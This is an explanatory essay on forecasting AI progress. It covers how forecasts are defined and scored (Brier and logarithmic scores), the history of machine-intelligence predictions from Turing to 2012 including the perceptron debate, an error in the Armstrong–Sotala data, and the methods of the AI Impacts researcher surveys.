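# Forecasting the pace of neural-network progress: why predictions go wrong and how to guard against failures of imagination

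## What a forecast of AI progress says and how it is scored

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Most current forecasts concern neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a training process gradually adjusts using large amounts of data, whereas an older kind of program follows rules written by hand. Nobody can determine a network's abilities from its design, so people who follow the field rely on outside measures of progress.

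One of these is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, developers have multiplied the training compute of leading language models, the networks behind chatbots, by about five every year since 2020, doubling it every 5.2 months. Compute measures the effort put into a model, but most users care about its performance, which researchers compare using benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

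AI progress can also be measured by economic use. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, and the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025. He saw no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Someone can therefore forecast benchmark scores well and still be wrong about the economy.

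### What a forecast can be about

Forecasts of a measured quantity are the easiest to check because their error can be calculated. FrontierMath, for example, is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best AI system would score 32% on it by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, so his forecast was at least 62 points too low.

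Other forecasts concern whether an event will happen by a certain date, such as an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Such events are less clearly defined than they look. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the system must work within the students' time limit and whether the contest's own judges must mark its answers. Todd gave a 7% chance that by December 2027 AI would solve a famous open problem of the Millennium Prize kind (seven problems, each with a million-dollar award). OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026. A question that required only a published proof would have closed that month, but one that required the award could stay open for years.

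Other forecasts are about a loosely defined state, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, treat AGI as a family of related concepts. Some people use the term for machines that can do most economically valuable work, some for machines that match top experts at virtually every mental task, and others for machines that can take over AI research. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is widely used in products, and when it has measurable effects on society. By their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

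The forecast date for human-level AI can depend heavily on how the term is defined. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tried to define it with adjustable numbers. A machine had to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. For readers who care about jobs, he offered an alternative of 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and human cost. The second definition is laxer on occupations and far stricter on cost, so a machine could meet either one years before the other.

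In late October 2025, forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post predictions, differed by more than five years depending on how a question defined artificial general intelligence (AGI). One question, first published as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system to pass as human in a text conversation, score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the Atari game "Montezuma's Revenge" within 100 hours of play. Metaculus later changed the term in the title to "weakly general AI". The community estimate for this question, now Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was October 2027. For "general AI", which the site defines more demandingly, a crowd of about the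 same size estimated June 2033.

Survey answers show an even wider gap, though its cause is less clear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. The two conditions are nearly the same, but the questions also differed in their preambles and in what respondents had to think about just before, and Grace and colleagues do not know which difference produced the 69-year gap.

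### Dates, intervals and distributions

The simplest forecast is a single date, such as "AGI in 2030", but this leaves out how sure the forecaster is. An interval can include a probability, as when Muehlhauser put a 70% chance on human-level AI arriving between 10 and 120 years after 2016. A full probability distribution assigns a chance to every possible date, and to "never".

Few people have a full probability distribution in mind, so researchers build one from a few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. The average for HLMI gave a 10% chance by 2027 as well as the 50% chance by 2047. A headline that reports only 2047 omits the 10% figure, which might matter more to a government planning for bad cases. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*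 recommends always quoting two points from the distribution. Its example, for the automation of all tasks or occupations, is a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Even readers who know that a forecast date summarizes a probability distribution can confuse its median with its mode. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. They differ when the distribution is lopsided. AI forecasts usually are, because the event could come decades later than expected but hardly decades earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, even though the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event will not happen that year. The median year is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

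Journalists have made this mistake. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI development built around the year the group considered most likely (its mode). When the group revised its views that winter, several newspapers reported that its prediction had slipped from 2027 to the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that these articles compared the old mode with new figures of a different type. The Washington Post, for example, compared it with the new median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay about a year shorter than the newspaper's comparison suggested.

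### Resolution and scoring

Someone has to settle what happened before a forecast can be scored. Forecasters call this step resolution, and a good question sets the rule for it in advance. The Metaculus question on four tests resolves when somebody demonstrates a system that passes them, or when its developers credibly state that it can. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The answer is the date when the developers first described the system in public, even if the vote comes later.

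Forecasts on yes-or-no questions are usually scored with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, gives the formula as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

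Squaring the error makes it best for forecasters to announce what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so announcing q gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

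The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a forecast of probability p, the score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The two rules treat unlikely events differently. For example, one forecaster might give an event 2% and another 10%, with a 50% answer for comparison.

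| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the event happens, both forecasters do similarly badly under the Brier score, at 0.96 and 0.81. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The second forecaster thought the event five times as likely as the first did, so their logarithmic scores, 3.91 and 2.30, differ by the logarithm of five. A forecaster who had said 0.1% would score 6.91, and one who had said zero would get an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Todd's 7% on the mathematics problem gets a Brier score of 0.86 and a logarithmic score of 2.66.

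One such event doesn't show that 10% was the better judgement, because events that deserve a 2% probability still happen one time in fifty. Over a long series of similar events, a forecaster who always says 10% gets a better Brier score than one who always says 2% if more than about 6% of the events occur, and a worse score if fewer do. For the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 5%.

A long series of forecasts can also be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should occur. Establishing calibration takes many resolved questions, which is a problem for AI forecasting. Metaculus has a good calibration record on resolved questions, mostly short-term ones, but Sarma and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented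 event. Nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI, which can happen at most once.

### Compared with what?

A Brier score of 0.10 can be very good or very poor, depending on the questions. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about real-world events, *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists an average of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitics) and 0.121 for the general public. Picking probabilities at random would score about 0.333. The superforecasters' score was about a fifth lower than the public's, which is a meaningful gain on the same questions.

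The same 0.096 would be a poor result on other questions. Suppose 95 of every 100 questions in a set resolve "no", as may well happen with questions about dramatic events in the next month. Someone who knows only that base rate and answers 5% every time will average 0.0475. Scores therefore need a baseline, which is the result a simple rule would get on the same questions. For yes-or-no questions, the rule is often to answer with the base rate. For quantities, forecasters commonly use "no change" or "the trend continues".

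"No change" is a weak baseline in a field where training compute grows fivefold each year. "The trend continues" is a much stronger one, but the forecaster has to choose which trend. Epoch AI measured gains on its index of 6 points a year for models without the reasoning technique and 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. Early in 2025, forecasters could not tell whether the faster rate would last. Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the two trends, and they were too low because progress continued at the faster rate.

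The scale used to extend a trend also matters. If a benchmark score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, continuing the trend could mean adding two points, which takes a model at 10% to 12%, or doubling again, which takes it to 20%. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this in his early forecasts. A baseline is also a forecast with its own assumptions, and choosing one after seeing the results can make almost any forecaster look good.

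### Precise enough to test, honest about ignorance

All of these tools require a precise forecast. "AI will transform society before long" can never be proved wrong, because its author can always say that the transformation is still coming or has already begun. The Metaculus question can be settled because it replaces general intelligence with four tests, but a system might pass all four without being what most people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that such narrow definitions probably make the dates on forecasting sites earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because narrower targets are easier to hit. A date as exact as "March 2029" also implies more knowledge than anyone has in a young field with few resolved forecasts.

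A probability distribution lets forecasters name an exact target while admitting that they are unsure when it will arrive. But a very wide distribution is hard to score for a long time. Muehlhauser's 70% interval runs from 2026 to 2136, so an arrival at any time in those 110 years would fall inside it.

A narrower distribution may put little probability on what happens. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest revision of its timelines, that AI assistance was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had published distributions from their mathematical model of AI development, and even the most aggressive gave a speed-up that large by November a probability below 4%. If their estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above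 0.92 and a logarithmic score above 3.2. The outcome is uncertain, because they derived it from an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which put the overall speed-up at about 2 but would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3. Still, Lifland and colleagues took the mismatch as a sign that the model was wrong and began looking for faults in its settings and structure.

Uncertainty about a model's structure is harder to handle than uncertainty about its settings. A model's distribution covers only the outcomes it can produce with different settings, so a process that its builders left out gets no probability unless they add some by hand. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke called the human version of this gap a failure of imagination and distinguished it from a failure of nerve, the refusal to accept what known facts already imply. A forecaster can reserve some probability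 for outcomes that nobody has described. The scoring rules give a strong reason to do so, since the logarithmic penalty is infinite if an outcome given zero probability happens, but they don't show how much to reserve.

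## Predictions of machine intelligence from 1950 to 2012

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest and most exact forecasts of machine intelligence. In 1950 he described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. Later writers often shorten this to a prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2000. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) does so in one of its examples. Turing's actual prediction was weaker, since the machine had to fool only three interrogators in ten for five minutes. Hardly anyone in the next twenty years gave both a date and a test as precise as his.

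### What the founders of AI expected

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. In a second study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original predictions and read them in context to find out how wrong the field's founders had been. He concluded that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the founders thought such machines might take only a couple of decades to build.

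In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as human minds had. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. The chess forecast is easier to check. IBM's Deep Blue first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, so it took forty years instead of ten.

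I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, was unusual in giving a range. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would build such a machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. People could then use the machine to design a better one, and he expected an "explosion" of progress to follow. In 1962 he predicted that the explosion would come in 1978 and estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, for about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

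In eleven years, Good's central date moved about fifteen years later, though his target had also become more demanding. A factor is a sensible way to express doubt about a waiting time, but his was far too small. Even if the chatbots of the early 2020s count as useful artificial brains, the wait was more than sixty years, and his range would have needed a factor of at least three to include it.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, made vaguer forecasts. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within the lifetime of his generation (he died in 2016). Because he said "may", no outcome could prove him wrong. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

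Part of this optimism came from an assumption about chess. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, many early researchers believed that playing great chess relied on the same few principles as all other intelligent behaviour, so a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. They also expected to learn within a few years how people think. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else, which showed that the assumption about chess was false.

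Some of their colleagues were unconvinced even then. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. John Pierce, research director at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested at the same panel that machines good at recognising patterns or translating languages might have to be organised quite differently, with each function spread over many components and no single component doing an easily described job. He warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent. His description fits modern neural networks well. Most early papers on AI contained no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that the doubters had less reason than the optimists to write down their forecasts.

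### How the legend grew

Popular accounts make the early forecasts sound worse than they were. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he explained that people would keep the jobs where they had a comparative advantage, meaning those where machines gained least over them. His examples were driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of manual work and problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level machines in mind.

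The context only partly excuses Simon's forecast. He expected employing people to remain cheaper for many tasks, so he did not predict HLMI as the AI Impacts surveys define it. But a worker can have a comparative advantage at a job even when a machine does everything better, and Simon introduced the sentence with the word "technologically", so the passage is consistent with a very strong technical claim. As a forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980, the sentence was still badly wrong.

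Marvin Minsky may never have made the prediction that is quoted most often. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called the quotation made up in the 1990s. Bert Raphael, who had shown Darrach around, said that many of the article's direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the robot's name and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

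Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that intelligent machines might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered his earlier view in his own favor. Still, the *Life* figure is not good evidence of what researchers believed.

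A better guide is a 1972 survey in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding). Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee write in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) that a majority expected to wait 50 years or longer, but only 42% chose more than 50 years. The median answer was between 20 and 50 years, or between 1992 and 2022. The 27% were certainly wrong, and the 42% were right by most definitions of human-level intelligence. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident the respondents were.

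The legend also includes a second wave of hype about human-level machines in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists to one narrow job. One that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers who remembered the 1960s were already worried. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could lead to one.

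### The perceptron, and a method most people gave up on

Simon and most of the other founders wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Neural networks were the rival approach, and predictions about them included some of the most extravagant early claims as well as some of the worst underestimates.

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron. It had a grid of sensors, a layer of "association units" wired to them at random, and an output unit that fired when the combined signal was strong enough. Training changed the strength of the signals. That July the US Navy, which funded the work, held a press event where Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron that learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or right of its field of view. It got 97 out of 100 right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the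 machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged them. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as claiming in 1958 that people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious. Rosenblatt (1958) was more careful in his own article, where he wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He expected speech translation to come one stage later and automatic pilots in the more distant future. He expected no practical uses soon, and said that the next stage might take two years or ten. Neural networks now do everything on that list, so he picked the right method and tasks but was about half a century too early.

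The machine's abilities in 1958 were far more modest. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that it judged images by how much they overlapped on the sensor grid. If squares and triangles of similar size had appeared at random on either side, it could not have told them apart.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of simple neural networks. For example, suppose an output unit has two inputs with connection strengths w₁ and w₂, and fires when the sum of the strengths of its active connections exceeds a threshold θ. No choice of strengths and threshold makes it fire when exactly one input is active and stay silent otherwise. With no input active the sum is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so θ is at least 0. With one input active it must fire, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁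 + w₂ > 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active.

A network can compute exclusive-or, which requires the output to fire when exactly one of two inputs is active, if it has an extra unit between input and output. This unit fires only when both inputs are active, and it sends a signal of −2 to the output unit. With connection strengths of 1 from the inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit then receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and correctly stays off. Neural-network researchers had known this for years, but they lacked a reliable procedure for training networks with such intermediate layers.

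Minsky and Papert proved that the difficulty grows with the size of the grid. To decide whether the number of active points is odd or even, at least one association unit has to look at every point, which defeats the purpose of combining local evidence. Their theorems covered machines with a single trainable layer. For networks with more layers they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. That judgement mattered more for the future than the rest of the book, and many readers took it as part of the proof, although it was a forecast without a date or a probability.

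Neural-network researchers disputed it at the time. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, said that the critics had mistaken a temporary handhold for the final structure, and that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. The book was only one cause of the field's decline, contrary to the usual account, and Olazaran calls it the "last push". The neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute had stopped when its money ran out in 1966, and Rosenblatt had failed to win larger grants well before 1969. He died in 1971.

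The revival came in the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart and colleagues showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method measures the error at the output, works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts each one a little. In a history of the method, Yuxi Liu attributes the twenty-year delay to the assumption that artificial neurons had to be either on or off, the aim of building logic circuits, the fear that training would get stuck in poor solutions, and bad luck. The field grew from about 200 researchers in 1986 to about 1,200 in 1988.

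Many experts still expected neural networks to fail again. Tomaso Poggio, a leading researcher on machine vision, saw "a good possibility they will go the way of perceptrons". Daniel Hillis, who designed parallel computers, found the hope that intelligence might emerge from a large enough network seductive, because nobody would first have to understand intelligence, but he thought it gave builders no practical guidance. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a neural-network programme in 1988, a deputy director called it a gamble that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones did poorly on small problems, and he admitted that no theory supported this. A study for the agency had led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months.

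The gamble was sound, but the evidence for it took much longer than 28 months to appear. In 2012 a large neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

### What the critics got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the symbolic approach in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that the early programs had succeeded on problems with clear rules, and that people handle ambiguity and notice what matters in a situation without searching through a list of possibilities. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he read it with fifty years of hindsight. AI researchers rarely answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did. According to Olazaran, Minsky remarked at a neural-network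 conference in 1988 that he had been wrong about Dreyfus but hadn't admitted it yet.

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although other passages show that he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic techniques of the time. That narrower claim has held up well, but the literal one is false, because neural networks run on digital computers and can handle ambiguous language and messy images.

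In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill argued in a report to the British government that AI methods which worked on small, simplified problems broke down on larger ones, because the number of combinations to search grew explosively. AI researchers soon came to similar conclusions. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that the field was in "explosive growth" when he arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, but that a few years later he saw the simple demonstrations had turned out to be nothing more. But Lighthill also expected the search for general-purpose intelligent machines to split into industrial automation and brain research. The government used his report to justify ending AI funding at all but two universities, then restored the funding in the 1980s.

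In 1966 an American committee found that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not in immediate prospect, and the US government cancelled all its funding for the subject. The committee was right about the immediate prospect, but its finding gave little indication of what research might produce in thirty or fifty years.

### Dates drawn from computing power

After about 1973, few experts wrote about human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched for published forecasts and found only three from 1971 to 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one. For all three, the forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer speed until it reached that level.

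In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, but they did not achieve human-level intelligence.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who generalized the growth of computing power into a law of accelerating change, predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Neither deadline has passed.

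Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a predictable amount of money and labour, from progress by "insight", which needs new ideas. Forecasts based on computing power treat AI as pure grind. Armstrong and Sotala accept this only if the forecaster can show that no new ideas are necessary, which most forecasters never try to do. For example, someone who knew in 1970 how fast every future computer would be would still not have known when researchers would learn to train layered networks with backpropagation.

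Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dated from 1859 and was unsolved when they wrote, to illustrate that nobody can predict when an insight will come. They added that the arrival of AI is even harder to predict, because the hypothesis is clearly stated and needed only a proof, whereas nobody knew which insights AI would need.

### The 95 predictions and a mislabelled column

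Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 published predictions about AI, dating from the 1950s onwards, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group of experts' answers. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

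The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. One popular theory holds that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, so that it might save them. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this. Of 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Another popular theory, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that expertise had not improved the predictions, because the two groups looked almost identical and both resembled 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI arriving.

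That often-repeated conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts went through the public data and found no column that divided people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model, a philosophical argument or some other basis. It marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, the same numbers as in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently compared experts who gave no reasons with a mixture of everyone else, and both accept this.

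The mislabelling put Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and others on both sides of the comparison, because they had only sometimes given reasons. It also left Brad Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, with a prediction labelled "expert authority". Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
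|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People working on general intelligence chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers, and about as often as futurists. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and a few more entries could shift these shares noticeably. The correction removes the evidence that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's, but it doesn't show that the experts were right, or even more accurate than the others.

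The sample is also lopsided. In a version of the collection with 65 individual forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people searching for predictions moved in some of the same circles. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that sampling from optimistic groups makes median dates about two decades earlier. Relying on voluntary public statements, where short forecasts are more likely to get attention, adds a bias of less than one decade.

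### Were they wrong before, so wrong now?

This history is hard to turn into a track record. In a 2019 study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, on any subject, and found that he could learn little from the old ones. Many are too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that beats people at chess but can do nothing else would count. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them no longer exist or contradict each other. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can tell a confident mistake from a cautious guess that failed. Few of the old exercises have a simple baseline for comparison, and most had no plan to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Even where one method did better than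 another, the studies seldom show why.

The AI forecasts have most of these faults, though Good's ranges are a rare exception. So the argument that AI forecasters have always been wrong, and must therefore be wrong now, rests on less evidence than it seems to.

All 15 predictions of human-level AI that had come due by 2012 failed, but this doesn't show that every new date is too early. Any forecast that comes due before human-level AI arrives has to fail, so the same failures would appear whether it arrived in 2030 or 2130. The failures do count against particular ways of forecasting, such as trusting a founder's intuition about the field, and each year without human-level AI is modest evidence against the shortest timelines.

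Past failures would be a stronger reason to distrust today's forecasts if the old forecasts had rested on the same kind of evidence. Simon and Minsky judged from a handful of programs that solved simplified problems. Their computers were slow by later standards; a Samsung phone from 2015 was about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. Forecasters now have years of measurements of computing power and performance. Forecasts that still rely on intuition deserve much the same distrust as in 1960, but those that extend a measured trend fail for different reasons, so an old mistake about chess is weak evidence against them.

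Some predictions were also too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Simon, Good and Rosenblatt were decades too early. Minsky and Papert dismissed layered networks that later worked, Poggio thought the revival of those networks might well fade, and Todd's recent forecasts of benchmark scores were far too low. A forecaster who corrected only for the optimists' errors would have moved every date later and done worse on neural networks. This history is a better reason to widen the range of a forecast than to move its date later.

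Forecasters in the 1960s could have avoided overoptimism, since Shannon and Pierce were more cautious than Simon and Minsky despite having the same evidence. Muehlhauser tried to guess which side he would have taken. He thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to them. After more than 40 hours of work on a serious estimate, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had come across Dreyfus. He can't test this guess because he already knew how the predictions turned out.

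## Surveys of AI researchers

Michie's 1972 survey polled 67 people once. Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, asked much larger groups of AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The repeated surveys show how researchers' expectations changed during the years when chatbots appeared. Some of the events that respondents were asked to date have since happened, so those forecasts can be checked.

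### From an email address to a date

Grace's team surveys researchers who published at certain leading venues during the previous year, rather than choosing experts by reputation. It emails every author whose address it can find. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Since 2023 the list has also included three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The selection rule is transparent, but it leaves out people whose employers don't publish their work.

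In 2023 the team invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took the survey, which it counts as a 15% response rate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tries to raise the rate by sending an advance notice and many reminders, and by paying respondents, at a cost of about $50 each for some 2,000 people. The invitation describes the subject as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk, so that worried researchers have no special reason to open it. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but the same analysis implies a rate of only about 10% for mailing lists of more than 20,000.

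The December 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 replies, or about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results. Grace's team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for analysis. The results came out in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had about 1,200 more respondents.

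To keep the survey short, the team randomly assigns each respondent a subset of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when HLMI would arrive, and 774 estimated when all occupations would be automated. On average, 96% of respondents who see a question answer it.

Respondents answer questions about timing in one of two formats. Half are given fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half are given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the chance that the event will happen by then. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve, and Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with one parameter for its shape and another for how far it stretches in time.

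A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a researcher's answers exactly. Suppose a researcher answers 5, 20 and 100 years for the three probabilities. A gamma curve that passes through the first two points reaches 90% after somewhere between 46 and 66 years. To get closer to 100, it has to miss one of the earlier points. A gamma curve also can't represent the answer "this has already happened". Nor can it represent "never", because its probability always approaches 100% over time.

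The last step is to average the curves year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i's curve gives to arrival within t years, the group's forecast is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Sarma and colleagues call the 2047 date for HLMI a median estimate, as many writers do, but it is not the answer of the median respondent, and the two can be far apart.

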